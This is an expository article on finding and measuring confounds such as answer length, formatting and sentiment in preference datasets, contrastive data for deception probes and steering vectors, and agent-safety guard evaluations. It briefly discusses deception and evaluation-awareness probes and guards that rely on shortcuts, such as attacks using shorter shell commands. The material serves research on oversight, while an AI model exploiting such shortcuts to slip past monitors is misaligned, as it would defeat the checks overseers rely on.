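# Automated confound auditing for preference data, steering datasets and safety evaluations

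## What confounds are and how they enter alignment data

Developers align and test AI systems with labelled examples, such as pairs of answers in which somebody marked the better one, transcripts sorted into honest and deceptive, and actions sorted into safe and unsafe. A confound is a feature that correlates with the labels in such a dataset but isn't what its makers wanted them to measure. Answer length is the best-known example. A model can learn the confound instead of the intended quality, and a model, or even a crude rule, can score well on a test that contains one without having the ability the test is meant to measure. Confound auditing, much of which is now automated, means finding these features, testing whether models rely on them, and removing them.

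*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) compares two answers to a prompt that quotes a tweet calling somebody an idiot and asks whether it is offensive. One answer spends well over 500 words on context, nuance and potential harm. The other is about 190 words long and opens with much the same point, that whether the tweet is offensive depends on context. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the long answer, while human readers preferred the short one. A dataset built on GPT-4's verdicts would record only that the long answer won, not whether GPT-4 favoured length itself or found something useful in the extra text. Both explanations are plausible, because longer answers usually contain more information. Hu and colleagues found that the amount of information in GPT-4's responses rose with their word count.

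### Preference pairs, probes and guards

A preference pair consists of a prompt, two responses and a label for the one that a person preferred. The preferred response is the "chosen" one and the other the "rejected" one. Sometimes an AI judge, a language model prompted to compare or grade responses, supplies the label instead. A reward model learns from many such pairs to give each response a score, and developers then use the scores to train another model or to select among its outputs. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons:

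P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here r(A) is the score of response A, and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73 and a lead of two gives 0.88. Training fits the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the sum of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all pairs. Only the difference between the two scores matters, so adding any quantity that depends on the prompt alone to the scores leaves the fit unchanged (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025, *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*).

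This procedure does not distinguish good reasons for a win from bad ones. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) work through a simple version for direct preference optimization, a method that trains a language model on the pairs without a separate reward model. They divide the features of a response into core features, which the preference actually depends on, and spurious ones, and give each a weight. A spurious feature can gain weight in two ways. It may predict the winner directly, as when longer answers win more often than not, or it may correlate with a core feature, as when longer answers are also more complete, and gain some of the weight that belongs to that feature. Both effects come from the distribution of the pairs, so collecting more pairs of the same kind does not remove them.

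Probes and steering vectors work on a model's activations, the numbers that a network computes internally while it processes a text. A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that predicts a property such as "this statement is a lie" from those numbers. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) includes two common kinds. One fits a logistic regression. The other subtracts the average activation of the honest examples from that of the deceptive ones, projects each new activation onto the resulting direction, and applies a threshold. A steering vector uses much the same subtraction to change behaviour. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, compute it as

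v = (1/|D|) Σ [a(x, y₊) − a(x, y₋)]

where D is the dataset, a is the activation at one layer, x is a question, y₊ is the answer that shows the behaviour and y₋ the answer that does not. Adding a multiple of v to the activations while the model runs should push its output towards the behaviour.

Both tools need a contrastive dataset, which is two sets of examples that should differ only in the concept of interest. The subtraction keeps every average difference between the sets, including unintended ones. If the deceptive examples mention money more often, the resulting direction partly represents money.

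A guard is a model that classifies an input or a proposed action as safe or unsafe, for example before an AI agent deletes a file. A safety evaluation of a guard compares its decisions with the labels on recorded actions.

### When a correlation counts as a confound

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, give a formal definition. A label y and an attribute a form a spurious correlation when

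P(Y = y | A = a) ≠ P(Y = y)

that is, when the presence of the attribute changes the probability of the label. In MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs, the word "never" goes with the label "contradiction" at an odds ratio of 2.86: the odds of that label are nearly three times as high when the word occurs. For preference pairs in random order the baseline is one half, so length meets the definition as soon as the longer response wins reliably more, or less, than half the time.

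Taken literally, the definition is too broad. It would make correctness a confound, since correct answers also win more than half the time. *Competency Problems* (2021) defends the broad reading for language understanding. It argues that meaning depends on how words combine, so no single feature should give any information about the label, and every simple correlation is an artifact. That assumption fits preference data less well, because refusing a harmless request is a simple feature of a response and also a good reason to reject that response.

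Calling a correlation illegitimate is therefore a judgment about the purpose of the label. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed how researchers make that judgment. Few used the statistical definition, under which "spurious" means non-causal. Most asked whether a feature was relevant to the task, whether it would still work on new data, whether a human would use it, and whether using it would do harm. These criteria can conflict. For example, tidal range dependably predicts how bright the night is because the moon's phase drives both, but the correlation is spurious under the statistical definition because neither causes the other. Length raises the same dispute. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, a study of length in preference training, allow that rewarding length may be legitimate where it brings more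 information.

### From annotation artifacts to reward models

The modern literature grew out of natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. For the SNLI dataset, crowd workers read a photo caption and wrote three new sentences: one definitely true given the caption, one possibly true and one definitely false. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the new sentences without the captions. The classifier had nothing to infer from, yet it labelled 67% of the SNLI test set correctly, against 34% for always guessing the most common label. On MultiNLI (also called MNLI), it reached about 53%.

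The clues came from the workers' habits. To contradict a caption, they often added a negation, as in "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks." To write a sentence that was merely possible, they added a purpose or an adjective, which also made it longer. To write a true one, they removed detail, for example by changing "dogs" to "animals". The worked example in the instructions used several of these patterns, and workers probably learned them from it. Three strong models of the time scored 85% to 87% on the whole SNLI test set but only 69% to 73% on the part that the caption-blind classifier got wrong. Gururangan and colleagues stress that the artifacts make no individual example incorrect. The problem is how often each pattern occurs with each label across the dataset, so an inspector who reads examples one at a time can approve them all and miss it.

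*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) groups such cases under the term "shortcuts", meaning decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail when conditions change. In the paper's toy example, a network is trained to tell stars from moons, but the training images show stars only at the top right or bottom left. The network learns the positions, and its performance drops to random guessing on test images that control for position. Fresh test images from the original source would not have exposed this, because they would have the same pattern.

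*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) extended the question to rewards learned from preferences. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar later measured how much of the problem goes unnoticed in the usual test, which uses new pairs of the same kind as the training data. They trained reward models on pairs in which truthfulness and instruction-following, both desirable features, were correlated to varying degrees. As the correlation rose from 0 to 0.9, accuracy on new pairs of the same kind fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%, while accuracy on pairs with a negative correlation fell from 64.5% to 57.8%. In UltraFeedback, the full dataset they drew on, the correlation is 0.63.

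### Where confounds enter

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, describe the making of a preference dataset as three steps in sequence:

P(prompt) × P(two responses | prompt) × P(label | prompt, responses)

Confounds can enter at each step. They can enter through the prompts when the people who judge the answers also write the questions. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar imagine medical experts who ask about niche topics, receive answers full of jargon, and like the jargon. Expertise then influences both the texts people see and the choices they make, which makes it a confounder in the stricter sense used in causal inference. A reward model trained on everybody's choices may learn to favor jargon for all users. Their experiment used HH-RLHF, a dataset in which annotators judged requests for help by helpfulness and attempts to elicit harm by harmlessness. When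 all the training examples kept this pairing of standard and prompt type, all three reward models they built scored below 55% on examples that reversed it.

The second step, generating the responses, determines which features can affect the labels, because a label can only reflect a difference between the two responses. Movva and colleagues compared two datasets whose annotators had received identical instructions. PRISM's answers came from 21 language models, and its pairs differ mostly in style, tone and willingness to answer. Community Alignment's pairs differ more in topic, and its answers came from a single model prompted to give four answers with diverse values. In some datasets, this step also sets the label. A program generates RLCD's rejected answers by adding a request such as "generate unhelpful outputs" to the prompt, so anything else that request changes will also correlate with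 the label. Singhal and colleagues found that always picking the longer answer matches 63.1% of RLCD's labels, compared with 55.7% in WebGPT, which people labelled. The tasks also differ, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Raters' tastes are another source of confounds. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) held prompt, model and position fixed and found that each extra standard deviation of length was associated with 5.56 more rating points. Length had the strongest association with ratings of any feature, although the survey had not asked participants about it. *BA-DPO* (2026) reports that when one answer in the MultiPref dataset was at least 50% longer than the other, raters favoured the longer one by about 2.7 to 1. The skew varies by dataset. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports that chosen responses in its data were only slightly longer than rejected ones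 and differed little from them in sentiment.

Movva and colleagues adjusted for length and still found large effects of other surface features, the properties one can compute without judging quality:

- Formatting: on LMArena, where users vote between the answers of two models, headings, lists and bold type raised an answer's win rate by 19 percentage points.
- Sentiment: in Community Alignment, optimistic framing that left out criticism raised it by 12 points.
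- Topic: in the same dataset, an emphasis on sustainability lowered it by 34 points.

These are correlations, and Movva and colleagues do not claim that the features caused the votes. They add that a model can learn a feature whether or not it caused them. Even a small skew can do damage. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce responses that a reward model scores highly, greatly amplifies a slight preference for length in the data.

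Contrastive datasets have the same three steps, except that the label usually follows from how the researcher produced the example. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) find in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that the choice of instructions accounts for 70.6% of the variance in the performance of deception probes trained on a pair of contrasting instructions. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tests eight earlier probes and likewise treats the make-up of the training data as the main difference between them. Layout can also easily become a confound. Researchers who want a probe for whether a model recognises a test take their "test" prompts from benchmarks, which have a characteristic format. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) argues that such a probe may respond to the format alone. Tan and colleagues guard against a smaller version of this problem in questions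 with answers A and B. They randomise which letter stands for the behaviour so that the steering vector does not simply encode the letter.

In safety evaluations, the confound often comes from what surrounds an action. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations*, found collections in which attacks used shorter shell commands than honest work, or in which a tool's name nearly determined the label. Another cue was a tag enclosing text injected from outside, which is hard to dismiss as a confound because the guard can also use it to recognize that the text comes from an untrusted source.

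### Three questions for an audit

Demirkiran and Ernstberger organize their audit as a sequence of three questions. They designed it for guards, but it applies equally to reward models, AI judges and probes.

To test whether a suspected feature predicts the labels, the auditor builds a crude rule that uses only that feature, such as "pick the longer answer", and scores it against the labels. This score is the feature's label predictability. A high score shows that a model could use the feature as a shortcut, but not that any model does or that the feature is illegitimate. A low score does not rule out a shortcut, because several weak features may predict the labels together.

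Do the model's outputs go with the feature? For a guard, the measure is a difference in blocking rates:

P(block | feature present) − P(block | feature absent)

The auditor measures the association between a feature and the model's output, preferably among cases with the same label. For a reward model, this could be the correlation between length and score. A large value makes the feature a suspect, but a perfect judge of quality would also give longer answers higher scores if they were better. In the safety audit, one guard blocked tagged actions noticeably more often, but rewriting the tag did not change its average blocking rate.

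Does changing only that feature change the output? Here the auditor makes a paired edit, altering the feature and keeping everything relevant fixed, and measures the average of

P(block | edited input) − P(block | original input)

A difference is causal evidence that the model responds to the edit. It is evidence of reliance on a confound only if the edit changed nothing else relevant, which is hard to arrange. Hu and colleagues, for example, tripled the length of GPT-4's answers by pasting each one three times, which added no information. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the originals. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the repetition making the responses worse, so GPT-4 could still favor length itself.

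Many models give varying outputs for identical inputs, so an auditor using paired edits also needs a placebo edit, such as extra white space, to measure how much outputs vary when nothing relevant has changed. An unchanged decision does not prove that the edited feature has no influence, because the underlying score may have shifted without crossing the threshold, or another feature may have supplied the same information.

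The first question requires only the dataset, the second requires a set of model outputs, and the third requires new inputs and new runs of the model. Examining a dataset is not enough to determine how a particular model uses it. Ravuru and Srivastava, whose method finds candidate features automatically, trained two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on the same sentence pairs. BERT relied on surface cues for "contradiction" that RoBERTa did not rely on.

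## Testing whether simple features predict the labels

The first pass over a preference dataset requires only the pairs, their labels and any records of how they were produced, not a reward model. The auditor starts by writing a sentence that defines the intended construct, the quality that the labels should measure. "The answer that a customer could act on without asking again" is specific enough to settle some cases in advance, whereas "the better answer" is too vague. For example, extra length may well help that customer, but bold type probably doesn't. The auditor should write this sentence before looking at any numbers, because it is easy to justify almost any feature after learning that it predicts the labels.

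The next step is a list of candidate features. The ones in this table are worth computing for nearly every preference dataset.

| Candidate | How to compute it | When it may belong to the construct |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Difference in tokens or words between the two responses | The longer answer covers more of the question |
| Formatting marks | Counts of headings, list items, bold passages and emoji | A list makes a procedure easier to follow |
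| Sentiment | Tone, from a word list or a language model's label | The user asked for comfort, or for a joke |
| Topic | Frequent words, or clusters of similar texts | One answer kept to the question and the other strayed |
| Refusal phrases | A search for strings such as "I'm sorry, but" | The request was harmful |
| Source model | The record of which model wrote each response | Some models write better answers |
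| Answer position | Which response the rater saw first, or on the left | Never |

Testing whether source model or answer position predicts the labels requires records that the publisher may have dropped. File order can't replace the position records because many files store the chosen response first. For the same reason, the auditor has to shuffle the responses within each pair before training any classifier, or the classifier will learn the order.

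### When a predictive feature is a confound

On the strictest view, any feature in the table that predicts the labels is a flaw in the dataset. *Competency Problems* argues for this view using the example of the word "amazing" in film reviews. The word occurs mostly in positive reviews, but it also occurs in sarcasm and after negations, so a competent reader judges the review as a whole. A model that relies on the word has learned how people tend to write reviews rather than how language expresses approval.

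The paper also works out why real datasets fail this strict standard. Suppose that "amazing" would appear equally often in positive and negative examples, but the person collecting them discards a negative one with probability r, perhaps because it sounds odd. For every positive example that survives, only 1 − r negative ones do, so

P(positive | "amazing") = 1/(2 − r)

This value is 0.5 when r is 0 and about 0.56 when r is 0.2. Collecting more examples in the same way only makes the departure from 0.5 easier to detect, so a statistical test finds more artifacts in larger datasets. The paper offers this as an approximation of how human bias affects a dataset, not as a theory of how annotators think.

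*Competency Problems* concedes that the argument depends on the goal. If the aim is only to classify film reviews accurately, using the word "amazing" helps. The paper also makes an exception in its own grammar data, where the task is to decide whether a phrase attaches to the verb, as in "ate spaghetti with forks", or to the noun, as in "spaghetti with meatballs". The combination of "have" and "of" predicts the answer almost perfectly, but the paper doesn't call it an artifact, because "of" hardly ever attaches to "have" in English.

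Preference data usually has the more practical goal of training a reward model to rank answers as careful readers would, so a feature that carries real information about quality is useful. Length is often such a feature, because an answer that sets out its reasoning on a maths problem is both longer and more likely to be right. A dataset builder could still meet the strict standard for length by adding padded answers that lose their comparisons, which makes sense if padding is a real danger. Doing the same for every feature that readers have good reason to care about would leave no simple feature that predicts which answer is preferred.

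Between these positions there is room for testing features one at a time. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, assembled 2.8 million texts with 317 million judgments that people had made for their own purposes, such as upvotes on jokes, paper acceptances and literary prizes. They put each predictive feature through three checks:

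- Does it capture something outside the text, such as the time of day when somebody posted a joke?
- Does it predict the outcome only through another feature, as when first-person language is common in a favoured genre?
- Does a language model, asked to audit the feature, judge it to have no value?

Posting time is easy to rule out as part of a joke's quality, since no reader counts it as a merit. Whether genre can be ruled out depends on the written definition of the construct, because a magazine's editors may legitimately want more of one genre. The language model's verdict is the weakest of these checks, because AI judges have their own stylistic preferences.

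### From one feature to a classifier

To test a single feature, the auditor takes the pairs in which the two responses differ on it and counts how often the response with more of it won. The number of such pairs matters as much as the win rate. Suppose that in 1% of pairs a phrase appears in only one of the two responses, and that response wins 90% of the time. A rule that picks the response with the phrase in those pairs and guesses at random in the rest predicts only 50.4% of all labels correctly.

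Dividing wins by losses gives the odds of winning, which are 1.63 for a 62% win rate. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so these odds already hold the prompt fixed. Contrastive datasets and safety labels usually consist of separate examples, for which the auditor needs an odds ratio. Suppose 60 of 100 texts that mention money are deceptive, compared with 200 of 500 texts that don't mention it. The odds of deception are 1.5 and 0.67, so the odds ratio is 2.25.

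Features that each predict the label weakly can predict it better together. For example, a majority vote of five independent features that each pick the winner 55% of the time is right 59% of the time. The auditor therefore also trains a classifier, typically a logistic regression, on the differences in all the listed features and measures its accuracy on held-out pairs. This feature-only baseline shows how well the whole list predicts the labels. Demirkiran and Ernstberger score crude rules of the same kind on agent-safety data.

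A low score from a feature-only baseline may just mean that the list of features is incomplete. Some of what people prefer is hard to put into words. Spangher and colleagues estimate that criteria people can state in words account for at least 85% of preference in code, mathematics, journalism and law, but only 61% to 85% in humour, creative writing and peer review.

A response-only baseline doesn't need a list of features. It trains a text classifier on both responses without the prompt, much as Gururangan and colleagues classified SNLI examples without the captions. High accuracy means that one can often tell which response won without knowing what the user asked. That is a clear warning for a label such as "follows the instruction". It is harder to interpret for a general label such as "better answer", since a fluent and well-organised response looks good with or without its prompt. Training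 the same classifier on prompts and responses together gives a useful comparison. If adding the prompt raises accuracy by only a point or two, this classifier can learn little from the labels about answering the question.

Both baselines can miss traces of the software that produced the data. One program may end each response with a blank line, use curly quotation marks where another uses straight ones, or cut texts off at a fixed length. To look for such pipeline artifacts, the auditor trains a linear classifier on character n-grams, which are runs of, say, three to five characters, including spaces and punctuation. The strings with the largest weights show what the classifier uses. Two trailing spaces have nothing to do with quality, but a string such as "step by" might, so the auditor has to argue whether it does. The auditor can then standardise spacing, quotation marks and line endings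 in every response and train again, and any accuracy lost came from those artifacts.

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes such an artifact in live comparisons between models. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini didn't consistently format their answers in Markdown (headings, lists and bold type) when used through the API. Scale AI showed users the raw output, and these models tended to rank lower. Their lower rank may therefore partly reflect an interface setting rather than the answers themselves.

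The way the auditor splits the data can also inflate any of these scores. If the same prompt appears in both training and test pairs, a classifier can memorise which kind of answer won for that prompt. Spangher and colleagues keep all the texts for a prompt or question on one side of the split. A group holdout is stricter, because it leaves a whole source model, annotator pool or template out of training. If a classifier reaches 70% on a random split but only 56% on a source model left out of training, then 14 of its 20 points above chance came from quirks of the sources it was trained on. The other six points carry over to new sources, but they may still reflect a confound, since a length bias would carry over too.

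### Statistical significance and the size of an effect

To test a win rate p̂ against an even split, the auditor computes

z = (p̂ − 0.5) / (0.5/√n)

where n is the number of pairs that differ on the feature. With 100,000 pairs, a win rate of 50.5% gives z = 3.2, a result that chance would produce about once in 600 tries. Yet a rule based on that feature would get only one more label in 200 right than guessing. In the formula from *Competency Problems*, it corresponds to an annotator who discards just 2% of the examples that don't fit the pattern.

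Small datasets have the opposite problem. The number of pairs needed to detect a true win rate of 55%, with 80% power (an 80% chance of a significant result) at the usual 5% threshold, is

n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45)) / 0.05]² ≈ 780

With 200 pairs, the test would detect the same effect less than a third of the time, so a null result from a pilot sample is poor evidence that a dataset is clean.

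Testing many features raises the risk of false alarms. If an auditor tests 20 independent features at the 5% threshold and none has an effect, there is a 64% chance that at least one looks significant. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, here to 0.25%, which raises the number of pairs needed to detect 55% to about 1,490. For long lists, many analysts prefer the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged features. Auditors can also choose features using one half of the data and test them on the other.

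*Competency Problems* applied a Bonferroni correction for all 28,000 words in SNLI. For a label with two equally likely values, a correction of that size would require a z of about 5. To be flagged, a word that occurs 100 times would then have to appear with one label 75% of the time, but a word that occurs 10,000 times only 52.5%. Earlier studies had ranked words only by strength of association, so they missed common words with slight skews. The new test flagged "for" and "to" as signs of SNLI's neutral label and "there" and "near" as signs of entailment.

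Such slight skews can still affect a model. The paper used single-word inputs to test a language model trained on SNLI. On average, strongly flagged words raised the probability of their label more than weakly flagged words did, by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. For a second model, trained on a different inference dataset called RTE, the difference was only 2.2 points. These figures are evidence of learned associations, but they don't measure how many real sentences the models got wrong, since nobody uses them on one-word inputs. They suggest that an auditor should keep a list of small, well-established effects instead of discarding everything below a cutoff.

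All these calculations assume independent pairs. On LMArena, the voting site now called Arena, users can continue a conversation after a vote and then vote again. In a dataset of 140,000 conversations that LMArena (2025) released, about 30% of the votes were second or later votes in a session, and one was the 118th in its session. LMArena counted only the first vote of each session when it described the mix of prompts. Popular prompts can also violate this assumption. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site caps how often its most frequent prompts may count, which removes around 10% of votes. An auditor who wants to keep all the pairs can instead compute the uncertainty by resampling whole prompts or whole sessions.

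### Separating list formatting from length

Simple features often occur together, and when they do, the win rate of one includes some of the effect of the other. In a constructed dataset of 3,000 pairs, exactly one response in each pair contains a list. The response with the list wins 1,860 times, or 62%, and it is also the longer response in 2,000 of the pairs.

| Response with the list is | Pairs | It wins | Win rate |
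|---|---|---|---|
| Longer | 2,000 | 1,400 | 70% |
| Shorter | 1,000 | 460 | 46% |
| All pairs | 3,000 | 1,860 | 62% |

A logistic model with both features can separate them:

ln(odds that the response with the list wins) = b_list + b_length × s

Here s is +1 when the response with the list is longer and −1 when it is shorter. The two rows of the table give two equations:

b_list + b_length = ln(0.70/0.30) = 0.847

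b_list − b_length = ln(0.46/0.54) = −0.160

Adding them and halving gives b_list = 0.343, and subtracting and halving gives b_length = 0.504. The function σ from the Bradley-Terry formula converts these back into win rates. At equal length, a response with a list should beat one without about 58.5% of the time. When both responses have lists or neither does, the longer one should win about 62.3% of the time.

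A simple average gives a rough check without logarithms. If the response with the list had been longer in exactly half the pairs, its win rate would have been the average of 70% and 46%, which is 58%. The raw figure of 62% is higher because the response with the list was longer in two thirds of the pairs. The longer response won 1,400 + 540 = 1,940 pairs, or 64.7%, and this raw figure is too high for the same reason. With this many pairs, the 95% interval for the list runs from 56.6% to 60.4%, so the list clearly has an effect.

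Accuracy alone doesn't show the effect of the list feature. Picking the longer response gets 64.7% of the labels right, and the model with both features makes the same choices because it favours the longer response in both rows of the table. Adding the list feature changes only the model's confidence. The auditor can see this change in the log loss, the average of −ln(probability given to the actual winner), which is 0.693 for guessing, 0.649 with length alone and 0.637 with both features.

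The figure of 58.5% is an interpolation, because no pair in the dataset has equal lengths. It also assumes that a list shifts the log-odds equally in longer and shorter responses, which these data can't test because the model fits two coefficients to two rows. Pairs without any lists could test this assumption, since the model predicts that the longer response wins 62.3% of them. Recording only which response is longer can also leave part of the effect of length in the figure for lists. This happens if, for example, the responses with lists are typically 300 words longer when they are longer, but only 20 words shorter when they are shorter. In that case, the auditor should use the actual word counts.

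Writing a list may make a response longer. If so, the length-adjusted figure measures only the list's effect beyond its extra words, and an estimate of the total effect of adding lists shouldn't adjust for length.

### Style control on LMArena

LMArena uses this adjustment on a large scale. Its leaderboard comes from a Bradley-Terry model in which each language model has a strength β, estimated from users' votes. In the terms of the checklist, that is a baseline with source model as its only feature. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), published when the research group LMSYS ran the site under the name Chatbot Arena, added style to the formula:

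P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + …)

Each z is the difference in one style feature, and each γ is that feature's estimated weight. The features were length in tokens and the numbers of Markdown headers, bold elements and lists. LMSYS divided each difference by the sum of the two values before normalising it, so a 20-token difference counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520.

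Length had the largest weight, at 0.249, against 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold. Between two equally strong models, a normalised length difference of one unit gives the longer answer a 56% chance of winning. When LMSYS left length out, the weight for lists was 0.111, more than three times as high. As in the constructed example, much of the apparent effect of lists came from the length of the answers that contained them.

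The rankings changed considerably for some models and not at all for others. These are overall ranks from August 2024:

| Model | No control | Length only | Markdown only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

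Controlling for length raised Claude 3 Opus by only two places, but controlling for Markdown raised it by eight, even though the Markdown weights are small. A model whose formatting is far from average can gain or lose a lot from a feature that has little effect overall.

Arena later tried a wider definition of style that included emoji counts and five levels of tone, assigned by Gemini 2.0 Flash. Under this definition, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, which Arena attributes to prompts such as "Roast me". A straight line fitted to a single sentiment score would have hidden this pattern, which is a good reason to tabulate win rates by category first.

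Arena now publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control, according to its Arena leaderboard dataset. LMArena's open-source package *Arena-Rank* computes these rankings. Style control that suits one kind of task may not suit another. In August 2025, the site made the unadjusted ranking the default for search after noticing that style had different effects there than in ordinary chat.

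Arena's regression now also includes features other than style. In spring 2026 Arena began turning some ordinary one-to-one chats into comparisons, and found two new biases in the votes. Users favoured the model on the left, and models from the same organisation as the one that had written the earlier turns. Arena added a term for each bias in May 2026. The released data from 2025 had already shown something like the second bias. Google's Gemini models did worse in later votes of a session, but the decline was smaller when another Gemini model had written the preceding answer. Arena also discards votes from conversations in which the user asks the models who they are, since a voter who knows the answer may be judging the brand.

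Scale AI's SEAL Showdown leaderboard applies the same kind of regression to a different group of users. A response 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Controlling for length alone moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth and Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth to tenth. Scale AI also added loading time to the regression and found that users preferred the slower response. The company suggests that people may take a long wait as a sign of careful work. Controlling for loading time moved the version of Claude Opus 4.1 that reasons at length before answering from second place to seventh. If the extra reasoning improved its answers, some of that drop penalizes the model for their quality.

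LMSYS acknowledges the same problem with length. Its analysis is observational, and a model that explains its reasoning may write answers that are both longer and better, so the estimated effect of length can include users' preference for the explanations. The adjusted ranking is best read as a possibly biased estimate of how the models would compare if their answers had equal length and formatting. LMSYS proposed randomised trials to resolve this problem.

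### Audits of open preference datasets

Length predicts the labels much better in some open datasets than in others, as the figures for WebGPT and RLCD showed. A result from one dataset is therefore a poor guide to another, and the calculation is easy to repeat.

In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) compared the preference labels and task mix of five open datasets used for direct preference optimization: TuluDPO, ORPO, UltraFeedback, HelpSteer and Code-Preference-Pairs. They used a language model to label every prompt by task, difficulty and quality, and an independent reward model to score both responses. In all but Code-Preference-Pairs, the chosen response scored higher in only 70% to 80% of pairs. The share was higher in Code-Preference-Pairs, perhaps because missing features and syntax errors make the worse program easier to spot.

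The datasets also differ in topic. Requests for information make up 51% of HelpSteer and 49% of UltraFeedback, but 38% of TuluDPO and 37% of ORPO. Mathematics makes up 29% of ORPO and 17% of TuluDPO. This matters because a feature can have opposite effects in different tasks. A list may help in a set of instructions and hurt in a short story, and a dataset with both could show a win rate near 50% for lists overall. The auditor should repeat the main tests within each task category and count the extra tests in the correction.

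Djuhera and colleagues used their labels to build a mixture, UltraMix, from all five datasets, keeping pairs with good prompts and a consistent order of scores. UltraMix is 30% smaller than TuluDPO, the best of the five on average, and models trained on it did better on key benchmarks. This supports their conclusion that many of the discarded pairs were making models worse. The result doesn't establish that 20% to 30% of the original labels were wrong, because the reward model can also disagree with a label when the two responses are nearly equal or when the reward model is biased. They obtained similar results with a second reward model, but two reward models can share a bias toward longer responses.

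If a reward model favors the same feature as the labels, such as length, filtering by its scores can strengthen the confound while removing noise. Suppose the longer response wins 5,500 of 10,000 pairs, and a filter discards 2,500 pairs on which the reward model disagrees with the label. If the shorter response won 1,500 of those, the longer one wins 4,500 of the remaining 7,500 pairs, and its win rate rises from 55% to 60%. An auditor can catch this by recomputing the win rates after every filtering step.

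## Finding confounds that nobody listed in advance

Auditors using a checklist can find only the confounds on it. Few would have listed sustainability, the topic that counted so heavily against responses in Community Alignment. Several recent tools instead propose features from the data. Some train a small network on numerical representations of the responses, while others have a language model read examples and suggest what distinguishes them. Both kinds of tool must turn each proposal into something testable, because a long list will include coincidences and poor descriptions.

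### Learning features from differences between responses

Movva and colleagues' method, WIMHF (the initials of their paper's title), starts with text embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, here 1,536, that a neural network assigns to a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Subtracting response B's embedding from response A's gives a vector that represents how the two responses differ, but people can't interpret its individual numbers.

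WIMHF therefore trains a sparse autoencoder on these differences. This is a small network that has to reconstruct each vector from a short list of features, most of which are zero:

e(A) − e(B) ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z₃₂d₃₂

Each d is the direction of a feature, which the network learns once for the whole dataset, and each z is how much the two responses in a particular pair differ in that feature. Movva and colleagues use 32 features per dataset, of which about four are active for any one pair, so the network has to learn differences that recur. z is positive when A has more of the feature and negative when B does. Many sparse autoencoders discard negative values, but when Movva and colleagues tried that, the network learned redundant pairs of features, one for each response.

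This step doesn't use the labels, so a developer can examine the features before paying for annotation. The features describe what the dataset could measure, whatever the annotators choose.

The second step names the features. WIMHF shows GPT-5 five pairs from the top 5% of a feature's values and asks what distinguishes the responses, then repeats this with different pairs to get five candidate descriptions. A cheaper model, GPT-5-mini, reads 300 other pairs and marks which response fits each description better. The fidelity of a description is the correlation between these marks and the feature's actual values. WIMHF keeps the best description for each feature and drops the feature if the correlation isn't significant after a Bonferroni correction. On average, 19.6 of the 32 features passed this test, compared with only 4.9 when principal component analysis, a standard way of compressing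 vectors, replaced the autoencoder.

This test is fairly easy to pass, since a correlation of about 0.18 is enough with 300 pairs and 32 features. The average fidelity was 0.33. A feature described as "emphasizes sustainability" may therefore respond to other things too. Movva and colleagues treat the descriptions as a starting point and advise users to read pairs with a range of feature values before drawing conclusions.

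The third step brings in the labels, with one logistic regression per feature:

P(A wins) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

Here ℓ is the difference in word count, so β measures the effect of the feature at equal length, as in the earlier example with lists. WIMHF converts β into a change in win rate. It doesn't adjust each feature for the other 31, so when two features often occur together, the estimate for one can include the effect of the other.

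### What WIMHF found in seven datasets

Movva and colleagues applied the method to votes on LMArena, Community Alignment, HH-RLHF, PRISM, Reddit replies ranked by upvotes, PKU-SafeRLHF and the preference mixture used to train the Tulu 3 models. They removed prompts with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding questions, because embeddings are unlikely to register whether an answer is right. These are some of the effects they found:

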